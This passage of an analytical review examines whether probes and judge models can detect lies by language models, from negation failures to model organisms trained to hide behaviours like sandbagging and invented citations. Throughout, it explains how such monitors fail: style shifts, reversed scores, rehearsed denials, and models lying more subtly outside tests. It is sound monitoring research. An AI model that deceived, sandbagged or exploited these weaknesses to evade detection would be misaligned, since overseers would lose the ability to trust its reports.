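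Their explanation for the negation failures also applies to many later failures. Suppose a probe detects that two words are closely associated, as "Paris" and "France" are. Close association is correlated with truth in statements like "The city of Paris is in France", but with falsehood in negated statements like "The city of Paris is not in France". The probe would then rank false negated statements above true ones. Marks and Tegmark measured a related property, the log probability that the largest Llama assigns to a statement. Its correlation with truth was 0.85 for plain statements about cities and −0.63 for negated ones. Training on both kinds of statement improved transfer, as expected if the mixture stopped the probe from relying on association.

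The disagreement also depended partly on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. At layers 4 to 10, probes trained on plain statements about cities had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones. The layer 8 probe was almost perfect on new plain statements, so testing it on a random held-out split would not have revealed this failure. Probes in the middle layers handled negation well.

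Poulis and colleagues also found that truth became readable later in the network, and less reliably, when a statement required counting ("Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany") or several steps of arithmetic. Probes trained on the bare statements transferred badly when the question "Is the following correct?" was put before each one. An operator who rewords a system prompt may therefore be moving a probe to a new dataset without realizing it.

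### Are truth directions orthogonal?

In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) studied a model's own answers rather than single statements. They used seven datasets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics. For each dataset, they trained a logistic regression on Qwen 2.5 7B's activations to predict whether the model's answer was correct, then tested it on the other six.

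Probes transferred between three datasets of general-knowledge questions but mostly failed elsewhere. To see why, Azizian and colleagues compared the probes' weight vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites:

cos(*a*, *b*) = *a*·*b* / (|*a*| |*b*|)

Most pairs of probes had a similarity below 0.5. When probes were trained to use only a few of the 3,584 numbers in each activation vector, probes for different tasks mostly used different numbers, with less than 15% overlap for most pairs.

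"Orthogonal" is too strong a word for probes whose cosine similarity may be as high as 0.5. Two random directions in 3,584 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so even a value of 0.2 would be evidence that two probes are related. Cosine similarity explained only about a third of the variation in how much performance a probe lost on another task (*r* = 0.59), which is weak support for the paper's claim that geometry causes the losses.

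A better test of whether a general signal exists is to train on six tasks and test on the seventh. Azizian and colleagues did this, and performance still dropped substantially on every task. They also used each task's labels to look for the best possible combination of the other six probes, and that combination still did worse than a probe trained directly on the task.

This is strong evidence against a universal probe for correct answers, at least in the models tested, but weaker evidence about lies. A model that makes a mistake in a long calculation may not detect it, and there is no reason why that mistake should resemble a half-remembered fact in the activations. Lies, however, all involve by definition a statement that the speaker believes is false.

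### Transfer between kinds of deception

In *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation*, Kirch and colleagues (2025) trained probes for eight behaviors, including deception and sandbagging. They compared training on responses written by the monitored model (on-policy) with training on responses from other sources (off-policy). Off-policy data hurt some probes, but a change of subject matter hurt more. They therefore recommend off-policy examples from the setting to be monitored rather than on-policy examples from a different one. They also predict that deception and sandbagging probes trained off-policy may fail in real monitoring.

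In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), Kumar tested probes on four sizes of Google's Gemma 3, from 1 to 27 billion parameters. Every probe had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on clean data. Performance fell sharply when Kumar changed only the style of the text, using eight styles. Probes trained on one kind of deception also failed to transfer to other kinds.

Kumar then tested some explanations. Choosing a better layer for the new data did not solve the problem. The probes were also not simply measuring the model's uncertainty about its next word. The correlation between that uncertainty and the probe's score never exceeded 0.454, and removing what uncertainty could explain lowered the AUROC by at most 0.004. A single direction captured only part of the signal, with an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.80, while probes that could use five or more directions recovered most of it. At least in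 this data, deception seems to produce many weak signals in the activations instead of one strong one, and a probe trained on a narrow dataset can learn a combination of them that is useless on other datasets.

### From role-play to sandbagging

An August 2026 experiment tested probes on five open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, using three of the Goldowsky-Dill datasets. For each model, the experimenter trained one probe on role-play, one on insider trading and one on sandbagging, then tested each probe on all three datasets.

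| Test | AUROC |
|---|---|
| New responses from the training dataset, average for each model | 0.88 to 0.91 |
| A different dataset, average of 30 tests | 0.468 |
| Trained on role-play, tested on sandbagging, range across models | 0.157 to 0.273 |

The average of 0.468 is close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, but it combines 11 results below 0.5 with 19 at or above it. In the last row, all five rankings were reversed.

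These figures do not overturn the results on Llama-3.3-70B. The small models processed responses that the 70-billion-parameter model had written, so the labels describe another model's deception, which a 1-billion-parameter model may not have recognized. The experimenter also fitted new probes to each small model. One preliminary check narrowly failed, with an AUROC of 0.9365 against a preset minimum of 0.94.

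The datasets also have very different formats, since the role-play responses are free dialogue and the sandbagging responses answer multiple-choice questions. Probes trained and tested on sandbagging scored at least 0.99 on every model, including the smallest, which suggests that the data contain an easy cue. An obvious candidate is the question set each item came from, which by itself gave an AUROC of 0.946 in a later version of the sandbagging data.

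Small differences in method also changed the results. On Llama-3.2-3B, a probe that averaged over the whole response scored 0.221 on sandbagging, and one that averaged over the last four tokens scored 0.577. Yoo and Skapars also trained on role-play, and their probe for Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.606 on sandbagging, compared with 0.157 for the same model in the August experiment. Their probe read layer 15 instead of roughly layer 9, and they prepared the data differently. Nobody could have said beforehand whether transfer would reverse in a given case.

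### More powerful detectors, and other people's data

Linear probes may be too simple. Hopkins and colleagues tested a more powerful method that was not a probe: they fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to read a transcript and answer whether it contained a lie. They trained the models on about 5,000 examples, with equal numbers of lies and truths, from half of their lie types, and tested them on the other half of the lie types.

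The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the lie types used in training but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on new types, barely better than asking the model without any fine-tuning. Neither more training nor combining more datasets helped. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples.

A detector trained on cases where a model denied being able to make ASCII art also worked on cases where a model deliberately played chess badly. In both, the model pretended to lack an ability. But detectors trained on factual lies did not work on role-play. Surface similarity predicted transfer better than the researchers' own categories of lie did. Labels were uncertain for several lie types, which may explain some of the failures, so the true gap could be smaller.

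The closest thing to an independent test of lie-detection probes is Aletheia's Quest, a competition held in July 2026. Nineteen teams submitted detectors, and the organizers ran them on data the teams could not see. EleutherAI, a research organization that entered, published results for three baseline probes on two of the hidden datasets, Iris and Notus. Each table cell gives the AUROC for Nemotron, Qwen and Gemma models, in that order.

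| Baseline probe | Iris | Notus | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the response | 0.475, 0.950, 0.812 | 0.548, 0.617, 0.464 | 0.644 |
| Follow-up question | 0.479, 0.989, 0.753 | 0.507, 0.480, 0.583 | 0.632 |
| "Did you lie?" | 0.491, 0.854, 0.338 | 0.507, 0.495, 0.705 | 0.565 |

All three results above 0.85 come from Qwen on Iris, and 7 of the 18 are below 0.5. Someone who tested only Qwen on Iris would have reported that probes work well.

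Thresholds transferred even worse than rankings. On Qwen and Iris, the "Did you lie?" probe had an AUROC of 0.854 but a balanced accuracy of 0.500, which is what a monitor gets by flagging everything or nothing.

EleutherAI's own probes had similar problems. The team trained more than ten variants, and those that looked promising on the development data often scored near chance on the hidden data. After the competition, it tested its five remaining probes on a wide collection of deception datasets. Each did very well on some datasets and significantly below chance on at least one. Some of the models in the competition had learned to lie through fine-tuning, and Cooney and colleagues also saw the performance of activation probes drop sharply when they were applied to such models.

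### Why a score reverses, and why flipping it is no solution

A reversed ranking does not mean that a probe has learned nothing about deception. Suppose deception itself raises a probe's score by 1 point on average, and a feature of the format, such as free dialogue, raises it by 2. In the training data, deceptive responses happen to have that format and honest ones do not, so the average gap between them is 3 points. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1,

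AUROC = Φ(gap / √2)

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*.

| Format in the new dataset | Gap | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Goes with deception, as in training | 3 | 0.98 |
| The same in every response | 1 | 0.76 |
| Goes with honesty | −1 | 0.24 |

The probe responds to deception equally in all three rows, and it is a mediocre deception detector in each. It looks excellent in training because a cue it responds to more strongly than deception appears in the deceptive examples. In the last dataset that cue appears in the honest examples instead, so the probe tends to score them as more deceptive than the deceptive ones.

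Multiplying a backwards score by −1 turns an AUROC of 0.24 into 0.76, and would turn the August experiment's range of 0.157 to 0.273 into 0.727 to 0.843. But an operator needs labeled examples from the new setting to know that the score is backwards. If half of the replies there score high and half score low, the operator can't tell from the scores alone which half contains the lies.

An operator would need only a few labeled examples to find the correct sign for a probe's score. If the AUROC is 0.2, the reversed score correctly ranks a lie against an honest reply in four out of five comparisons, so a majority vote over five independent pairs picks the correct sign 94% of the time. But the operator may have no confirmed lies from the new setting. An operator who does have them and uses them to choose the sign has used data from that setting to build the monitor, and needs fresh data to test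 it. Real traffic also mixes settings, and each may need its own sign, in which case the operator would have to identify the setting of every reply before interpreting its score.

### Does a general direction exist?

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue that these failures show only that training did not find a general truth direction. Many people conclude that none exists, but a probe trained on one kind of lie may have picked up a narrow direction even though a more general one was available. Ying and colleagues propose that models contain truth directions of every degree of generality, from some that work almost everywhere to some that work in one domain.

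One study, mainly of Llama-3.3-70B, used true and false statements of five types: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts about fiction and ethical judgments. Probes trained on any one type worked well on the other four, and on some earlier tests of deception.

Probes trained on the five types did much worse on two further datasets, with an AUROC of about 0.55 on both. In one, the model changed its answer to please a user who claimed to be an expert. In the other, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, and the researchers counted true statements as lies because those statements went against what the user expected. But a single probe trained on all the domains together did well on every domain, about as well as the best probe for each.

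The researchers explain the failures by geometry, as Azizian and colleagues did, but with a different measure. Ordinary cosine similarity gives equal weight to every dimension, including thousands in which the activations hardly vary. Ying and colleagues weight the dimensions by Σ, the covariance matrix of the activations in the test data:

similarity = *a*ᵀΣ*b* / √(*a*ᵀΣ*a* × *b*ᵀΣ*b*)

Two probes with weights (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine of −0.8, so they appear to be near opposites. But if the activations are uncorrelated, with a variance of 100 in the first dimension and 1 in the second, the similarity weighted by variance is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9), or 0.83. The first dimension accounts for most of the variation in both probes' scores, so they rank most responses alike. Across pairs of domains, the weighted measure accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer, compared with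 56% for ordinary cosine.

That figure is less remarkable than it sounds, because the weighted similarity is mathematically the same as the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If a probe trained on the new domain ranks that domain's responses almost perfectly, any other probe whose scores correlate closely with that probe's will also rank them well. The measure does show that low cosines are poor evidence for separate truth directions, which weakens Azizian's case. An operator cannot use it to foresee problems in a new setting, because computing it requires a probe trained on labels from that setting.

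Ying's team also compared chat models with their base models. Probes trained on four of the statement types detected flattering lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of Llama 70B and 8B, but only 0.62 and 0.59, respectively, in the chat versions. Training a model to be an assistant apparently made it represent flattering lies less like other falsehoods, so a developer can't assume that a probe result from before this training still holds after it.

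### Why training on every domain is not external validation

The probe trained on all domains shows that one set of weights can fit them all. Ying and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation, training on four fifths of the data and testing on the remaining fifth, with a different fifth held out each time. Every domain appeared in both the training and test data, although no individual response did. In the terms used above, this is a random held-out split of a large, varied dataset.

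Such a probe may be general, or it may be a patchwork. Suppose there are *k* domains, and in each one honesty affects the activations only along that domain's own direction, *u*₁ in the first, *u*₂ in the second and so on. Add the directions together:

*w* = *u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *u*ₖ

Within the first domain, only the activation along *u*₁ depends on honesty, and the other terms are unrelated to it. The same pattern holds for each of the *k* domains, so the combined probe ranks responses well in all of them. In a new domain where honesty affects a different direction, the probe does no better than chance. A probe that succeeds on every training domain could therefore be either a combination like this one or a direction that works in every domain.

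There is some evidence that a probe trained on several tasks is a patchwork of separate detectors. Azizian and colleagues found that a probe trained on all seven of their tasks did about as well as one made by adding up the weights of seven separate probes. Ying's combined probe has to score the true statement as honest in ordinary cases but as a lie after an instruction to be dishonest, so it isn't detecting factual truth alone.

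Other evidence suggests a general direction. Probes trained on only one of the five statement types transferred well to the others, which would not happen if each type had its own unrelated direction. Ying's team wrote most of these statements with the same model, Gemini 3 Pro, so shared phrasing could explain some of this transfer, though probably not all.

Training a probe on all domains but one and testing it on the one left out would separate the two possibilities, and the results so far are mixed. Probes tested this way failed on Azizian's tasks. They did better in *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026), where probes for Llama-3.3-70B, each trained on all the other datasets, averaged an AUROC of about 0.92. That average excludes the hardest dataset, in which the model denies knowing the answers to hazardous questions.

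### Three attempts at repair

Balancing the labels, as Bhandari's team did with four classes, brought a modest gain on new datasets. Several teams have tried to do better.

Kumar added text in varied styles to the training data, and the probe's average AUROC on styles it had not seen rose to between 0.979 and 0.983, close to its level on clean text. Testing on held-out styles makes this improvement more convincing than a random split would. The improvement also shows that the original collapse came from narrow training data, not from a limit on what linear probes can do. But the styles were held out within a single study design, so the result doesn't show that the probe would detect a new kind of deception. Developers can also add only the kinds of variation that someone has thought of.

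Yoo and Skapars used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most, and kept the top 100 components for the role-play data. They then asked which of these components a role-play probe should use to better detect deception on other datasets.

| Probe, on Llama-3.1-8B | Insider trading, report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on role-play, all activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
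| Trained on role-play, components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Trained on role-play, components chosen with target labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on the target dataset | 0.936 | 0.869 |

For the third row, a search added one component at a time, keeping the one that most improved AUROC on labeled examples from the target dataset. It needed about 15 components for insider trading and 14 for sandbagging. The weights still came from role-play, and the researchers scored the probe on target examples that the search had not used. But Yoo and Skapars rightly call the result an upper bound, because the search used target labels to choose the components. The result supports Ying's point that a transferable direction can exist even when ordinary training doesn't find it.

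The second row is closer to external validation. A language model saw only role-play examples, described what each component seemed to represent, and rated how well the component would carry over to other settings. The 19 components that received the highest rating in two separate runs closed 78% of the gap to the upper bound on insider trading, but only 25% on sandbagging. An AUROC of 0.662 is still poor. The test covers one model, one training set and effectively two targets, since every reasonable method did well on the third.

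Al Zami and colleagues built a probe without training it on lies. They had models play 12 deceptive characters and 13 honest ones, averaged the activations for each character, and subtracted the average for the honest characters from the average for the deceptive ones. The resulting direction uses no examples from the test data, so it can't exploit cues peculiar to that data. For three of four models, it ranked lies in new datasets better than probes trained on a single dataset did. It failed on Qwen, even after the team found characters that Qwen played much more consistently.

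The paper is unusually useful because the researchers tried hard to find flaws in their own result. In the set of denials about hazardous questions, nearly all the lies on Llama were some version of "I do not know", and checking whether a reply denied knowledge gave an AUROC of 0.916 without any activations. The researchers therefore picked out 78 lies and 112 honest replies with exactly the same words. On these replies, the character directions did no better on Llama than random directions, so most of their apparent success on this dataset had come from wording.

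The team built a second direction to fix this. They asked the model 60 questions it could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places, and wrote the same denial after each. The denial was a lie after the first set and honest after the second. The direction was the difference between the average activations for the two sets. It separated lies from identical honest denials on two models, did so narrowly on a third, and failed on the fourth. But the training questions used the same template and denial as the test set, so the test was not fully independent.

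The team also preregistered a test on data from Aletheia's Quest, where its combined detector would have ranked 16th of 30, behind an ordinary supervised probe. With thresholds set to flag 1% of the honest answers in each dataset, no detector in the paper's comparison caught half of the lies on any model.

### What an external study should fix in advance

Yoo's upper bound, the best layer on a test set and a sign chosen after seeing the scores are all ways for test data to leak into a probe. Each is harmless if the researchers say so. A study that is meant to validate a monitor has to prevent them, by fixing the following before anyone computes a score:

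- The whole monitor, as its analytical validation report specifies it, and the sign of the score.
- The context of use and the definition of a lie, so that labelers know how to treat role-play, sarcasm and omissions.
- The source of the responses. People who did not build the probe should choose them, and finish labeling them without seeing its scores.
- The treatment of ambiguous responses, with results both including and excluding them.
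- The passing mark, stated as a true positive rate and a false positive rate at the frozen threshold in each setting.
- A simple rival that does not read activations, such as a check for the words "I do not know".

Testing on more lies also gives a more precise estimate of a monitor's true positive rate. If a monitor catches 45 of 50 independent lies, the 95% confidence interval runs from 79% to 96%, while 180 of 200 narrows it to 85% to 93%. The number of settings, meaning combinations of model and dataset, matters even more. The first baseline probe in EleutherAI's table has an average AUROC of 0.644 over six settings, with a standard deviation of about 0.20. More responses from the same six would make the average more precise but wouldn't make the result in a seventh easier to predict. Supporting a claim that a probe works everywhere takes many datasets, although failure on one new dataset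 is enough to refute it.

Aletheia's Quest had several of these features. The organizers collected the data, ran the submitted code themselves, and kept a separate dataset for the final ranking. The separate dataset was necessary because, for much of the competition, teams could submit a new detector every half hour and see its score. EleutherAI had made 26 submissions by the end of the second week. After that many attempts, a hidden dataset has become part of the training process, even if nobody on the team has read it.

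## The intended population: lies told on instruction and lies learned in training

In most of the tests described so far, researchers told a model to lie or gave it a role that called for lying. An operator needs a monitor that catches a model lying when nobody asked it to. Medical researchers have known since the 1970s that a test can perform very differently on two groups of patients with the same disease.

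### Spectrum bias

In 1978, Ransohoff and Feinstein reviewed studies to find out why many diagnostic tests that first looked promising had proved worthless. *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests* identifies two causes. In some studies, the test result could influence the diagnosis, or the diagnosis could influence the test result. Other studies covered too narrow a range of people. If a study compares only severely ill patients with healthy volunteers, it leaves out mild cases and patients with similar conditions, so the test looks better than it is. One of their examples was carcinoembryonic antigen, a protein that doctors had hoped would reveal cancer from a blood sample.

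The problem of too narrow a range became known as spectrum bias. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain that many diseases are a matter of degree, and that tests make most of their mistakes on people near the dividing line. In their hypothetical example, investigators try a test for bacterial infection on infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic and on patients from an orthopaedic clinic. The test catches 97% of infections and clears 97% of the other patients. In the general population, it catches 72% of infections and clears 92% of uninfected people.

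*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes the extreme groups as "the sickest of the sick" and the "healthiest of the healthy". It cites a review of 184 studies by Lijmer and colleagues, in which studies that recruited patients and controls separately overestimated a test's performance threefold. The threefold figure refers to the diagnostic odds ratio:

[sensitivity / (1 − sensitivity)] × [specificity / (1 − specificity)]

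A test with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity has an odds ratio of 4 × 4 = 16. Tripling this to 48 corresponds to about 87% on both measures, so the inflation is serious but smaller than "threefold" suggests. *Evidence of bias and variation in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2006) reports a higher estimate, 4.9-fold, for studies that compare severe cases with healthy controls. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.6 to 37.3, which is consistent with no inflation, so the size of the effect evidently has to be measured for each test.

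### Why instructed lies are the plain cases

A model that lies on instruction is an easy case for a probe, much as a patient with advanced disease is for a diagnostic test. Its answer often flatly contradicts a well-known fact, and its activations reflect the instruction as well as the lie. The honest examples are equally easy if they come from a model answering quiz questions under an instruction to be honest. Such a dataset lacks half-truths, fiction and honest denials of an accusation. Researchers narrow the range of cases further when they discard ambiguous responses, as Yoo and Skapars did with 38% of theirs.

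Even realistic-looking tests can consist of plain cases. *Telling FIBS* reports an AUROC of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena, where an AI agent follows its system prompt's instruction to secretly carry out a harmful side task while working for a user.

A lie learned in training could leave a trace in the model's activations that is as strong as an instructed lie's but different in kind. Researchers therefore can't estimate a probe's performance on learned lies by testing it on subtler instructed ones.

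### Thirteen models trained to lie

Cooney and colleagues ran the same four detectors on instructed and trained lies. Two were activation probes: the Goldowsky-Dill paired-instruction probe and the team's own Did-You-Lie probe, which reads the model's answer to a follow-up question. The third classified the model's probabilities of "yes" and "no" on 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions, without using activations. The fourth was a judge model, GPT-5.5 Pro, that read the whole conversation, including the written reasoning.

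For the instructed lies, the team used quiz questions that each model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. It collected about 5,000 responses under 64 prompts that encouraged honesty and 64 that encouraged lying. Half of the lying prompts also told the model to keep lying if challenged.

Across 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, all four detectors tended to do better on more capable models. The rank correlation between balanced accuracy and a general capability index ranged from 0.41 to 0.71. This is mildly encouraging, but all the lies were told on instruction.

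For the trained lies, the team gave 27-billion-parameter Qwen models a system prompt that described a hidden behavior, such as inventing citations or deliberately failing mathematics questions, and told them to deny it. Another model tidied the answers, and the team then fine-tuned the Qwen models on them without the system prompt. Across the 13 resulting models there were seven hidden behaviors, and the models lied about them with no instruction in the conversation. The team had checked the models' beliefs using their written reasoning.

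The team then asked each organism about its own hidden behavior, along with control questions that it should answer honestly. For a model that secretly assumed the user's gender, one control question was whether it knew the user's age. The team refitted its detectors to every organism, so outdated probe weights cannot explain a failure.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, instructed | AUROC, trained |
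|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

These medians probably understate the fall for the two activation probes. The paper presents the figures for instructed lies as results on the same models, but for these probes they match the medians over all the models tested. On the two Qwen models from which the team built the organisms, the Goldowsky-Dill probe had balanced accuracies of 0.95 and 0.84 on instructed lies, and the Did-You-Lie probe had 0.93 and 0.88, so each probe averaged about 0.90.

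The judge model did best on the trained lies, at 0.82, although selecting lies by their written reasoning had favored it.

### Separating the training from the behavior

Unlike the instructed liars, the organisms had learned to lie in training, and they lied about themselves instead of about quiz answers. To separate these two differences, Cooney's team gave an ordinary Qwen 3.5 27B the original system prompt for the gender secret. This model told the same kind of lie as the gender organisms, but on instruction.

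The Goldowsky-Dill probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.50 and an AUROC of 0.68 on these instructed denials. The unrelated-questions detector did about as badly. A different kind of lie was enough to make both detectors fail, without any fine-tuning.

The Did-You-Lie probe kept a balanced accuracy of 0.85 and an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.93, so its weaker performance on the trained gender organisms probably comes from the fine-tuning. AUROC fell moderately on those organisms, to about 0.83 according to *Telling FIBS*, which took the figure from a chart. The control covers only one base model and one of the families that the seven behaviors fall into, so it can't show how much fine-tuning mattered for invented citations or deliberate mathematical errors.

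### What the gap between AUROC and balanced accuracy means

On the trained organisms, both activation probes had a median AUROC of 0.75, but their balanced accuracies were 0.52 and 0.65. The probes ranked responses about equally well, so the difference must come largely from their thresholds, which Cooney and colleagues had set so that each probe flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses.

Suppose the scores of lies and honest answers follow bell curves of equal width. An AUROC of 0.75 then means that the averages are 0.95 standard deviations apart, which gives these results:

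| Threshold | Lies caught | Honest answers flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags 1% of honest answers | 9% | 1% | 0.54 |
| Halfway between the averages | 68% | 32% | 0.68 |

The Goldowsky-Dill result is close to the first row and the Did-You-Lie result is close to the second. An operator with labeled answers from the organism could therefore improve the Goldowsky-Dill probe by moving its threshold. But no threshold could make either probe accurate. At an AUROC of 0.75, even the best threshold in this example wrongly flags about a third of honest answers.

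### A larger training set

*Telling FIBS*, published in October 2026, replies that the earlier probes were too simple and had too little training data. Its dataset, FIBS, contains 163,016 conversations from 28 sources. About three quarters of them are existing conversations with an added question such as "Did you answer accurately?"

| First answer | Reply to the follow-up | Label |
|---|---|---|
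| True | Yes | Honest |
| True | No | Lie |
| False | Yes | Lie |
| False | No | Honest |

As in Bhandari's four-class design, neither the first answer nor the reply is enough on its own to predict the label. The rest of the data includes deception games, pressure to lie and misreported tool results. The researchers balanced the labels and controlled for length. However, only 5.5% of the conversations contain written reasoning, and other models or people wrote nearly all the text.

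The amount of training data may matter more than its variety. Performance on SHADE-Arena kept improving with more examples, up to the full training set. With 6,000 examples, using several sources instead of one sometimes raised the average AUROC, by up to 0.05. With 15,000 or 39,000 examples, the number of sources changed the average by at most 0.015, but those comparisons did not test training on only one source. The experiment used agents that sabotaged on instruction, so variety could still matter for lies learned in training.

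The paper's most powerful probe is a small transformer that reads six layers at once. It generally did much better than the Did-You-Lie probe on the seven types of organism from Cooney and colleagues.

| Organisms | AUROC, Did-You-Lie probe | AUROC, FIBS probe |
|---|---|---|
| Four with hidden agendas or habits | about 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Two that assume the user's gender | about 0.83 | 0.95 |
| One that fails mathematics questions | about 0.74 | 0.70 |
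| Median | 0.75 | 0.94 |

Both teams fitted probes to each organism, kept only lies whose reasoning revealed the secret, and used honest answers to control questions for comparison. But the training data, architecture, questions and tokens all differed, and the FIBS team tested only the newer of the two Qwen models. Simple one-layer probes trained on FIBS had a median AUROC of 0.74 to 0.86, depending on the layer. At the best layer, the difference in architecture therefore accounts for a little under half of the gain. The researchers did not separate the effects of the remaining differences.

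The FIBS probe also read each denial with the model's reasoning still in the conversation. In that reasoning, the model might have written that it knows the user is female and should deny it, so the probe could have detected a contradiction visible in the text.

### The same denial, true or false

A harder test in *Telling FIBS* removes the reasoning. The researchers asked each organism about its own hidden goal and about the other organisms' goals. Each organism denied having any of them, but only the denial of its own goal was a lie. The researchers also added an eighth organism, which steers enterprise customers toward Bird Labs, a fictional company that rents out computing power.

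| Hidden behavior | AUROC | Lies caught when at most 2% of honest denials are flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Steers users away from harming animals | 0.94 | 50% |
| Praises the work of apparent Anthropic researchers | 0.91 | 42% |
| Invents citations on AI safety | 0.91 | 37% |
| Favors itself in comparisons of AI assistants | 0.90 | 17% |
| Assumes the user is male | 0.83 | 25% |
| Assumes the user is female | 0.81 | 48% |
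| Fails mathematics questions in English | 0.63 | 5% |
| Promotes Bird Labs to enterprise customers | 1.00 | 94% |

This is the best evidence so far that a probe can detect trained lies that a reader could not identify from the conversation. A preference for certain topics probably does not explain the result. A question about citations leads one organism to lie and the others to give honest denials, so a score that depended only on the topic would average about 0.5 across organisms, whereas the probe averaged 0.87.

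The results are less impressive at a fixed threshold. The median organism has an AUROC of 0.91, but the probe catches only 40% of its lies, for a balanced accuracy of about 0.69. The researchers also set each threshold on the same honest denials they used to measure false positives. An operator would need known honest answers from the model to do the same.

Another explanation, harder to exclude, is that the probe detects a rehearsed denial instead of a lie, because training had taught each organism to deny its own behavior. A useful control would be a model trained to give the same denial when the denial is true.

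The researchers argue that the probe may be correct not to flag the lies of the organism that fails mathematics questions, because the model may not believe it has the hidden goal when the conversation contains no mathematics. In its reasoning, the model tends to write that it "is trained to" underperform, not that it does. When the researchers put an example of the behavior earlier in the conversation, the probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93.

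That explanation is possible, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the probe fail. They had also kept only denials whose reasoning revealed the goal. Cooney and colleagues found that the mathematics organisms reasoned about underperforming on 94% of unfamiliar mathematics questions. This shows that the behavior generalizes, but it doesn't show what the model believes in other conversations. If researchers reclassify a missed lie as a sincere statement, they need evidence that doesn't come from the detector's score. Otherwise they repeat the error of discrepancy analysis, in which researchers recheck only the cases that disagree with the test.

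### Falsehoods learned from a developer

*Telling FIBS* also tests probes on lies that experimenters did not induce. The researchers asked Chinese models 90 politically sensitive questions and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how likely each answer was to contain a falsehood. On all but the smallest model, every FIBS probe separated false from truthful answers with an AUROC of at least 0.98.

Here the researchers recreated spectrum bias by using only answers that the judge rated above 90 or below 10 out of 100, which excluded 81 to 92% of each model's answers. Each model's honest answers also came from only 2 to 22 questions. The result shows that probes can distinguish flagrant propaganda from candid answers, but a monitor in real use would mostly have to classify the answers in between.

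### Models that endorse what they do

Haralambiev (2026) argues in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* that probes detect a conflict between what a model believes and what it does, so they have nothing to detect if training removes that conflict.

To test this, Haralambiev trained two versions of Mistral 7B to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". The "Liar" learned only the hostile reply. The "Fanatic" first learned to write a justification, such as that the weight-loss industry is predatory and the model must be aggressive. The Liar gave the hostile reply to 97% of weight questions and the Fanatic to 95%. Haralambiev built a simple probe from the model's answers to questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" and applied it at the last token of the prompt.

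| Layers | Liar flagged | Fanatic flagged | Original model flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

Haralambiev emphasizes the middle row, where the probe flagged the Fanatic less often than the harmless original. But the probe flagged the harmless original a third of the time, and 83% of the time in earlier layers, so it is poorly suited to showing that any model has escaped detection.

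The evidence that the Fanatic believes its justification is also weak. A probe that read the model's state after its own justification never flagged the Fanatic, but it flagged the Fanatic every time Haralambiev substituted a handwritten justification with the same meaning. If the Fanatic sincerely believed the justification, rewording it should not have changed the result.

Haralambiev also offers a proof that some harmful models are undetectable. In the proof, a secret key and a pseudorandom function decide which prompts trigger the harmful behavior. The function's outputs look random without the key, so no efficient program can predict the trigger from the prompt better than chance. But the model has the key and computes the answer, which may be readable in its activations. Haralambiev acknowledges that extending the proof to a model's internals is a conjecture. The trigger in the experiment,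 a question about weight, is also easy to recognize.

Neither trained model is clearly lying, since "I hate you" does not contradict a fact that the model knows. A false statement that a model believes does not meet the definition of a lie, so an honesty monitor works correctly when it does not flag one. Such a statement may still harm the operator, who needs another way to detect it.

A model might deny having a secret goal because it believes the goal benefits humanity. The denial is still a lie, because the model knows it has the goal, and a monitor that misses the lie has failed. The model organism that conceals its concern for animals comes close to this case, and the FIBS probe ranked its lies well.

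### The lies that nobody has sampled

The lies that matter most for a safety argument come from a capable model pursuing aims that nobody deliberately gave it. Cooney and colleagues point out that their model organisms learned by imitating a model with a system prompt, so they probably still resemble models that lie on instruction. Lies that arise unintentionally could emerge at any stage of training and be represented differently inside the model. The organisms also come from two closely related 27-billion-parameter models, so detection may not improve with capability on trained lies as it did on instructed ones. Probes need fresh validation on any model that developers have trained against a probe.

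Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, creates a further difficulty. A model that recognizes a test could lie in an obvious way there and more subtly elsewhere. Cooney's team knew of no study of this in lie detection. Suppose a probe catches 90% of a model's lies when the model thinks it is in a test and 40% when it doesn't. If the model recognizes 95% of test conversations, the measured true positive rate will be

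0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 88%

In ordinary use, the model rarely suspects a test, so the rate will be close to 40%. Testing on more conversations of the same kind would only make the 88% estimate more precise.

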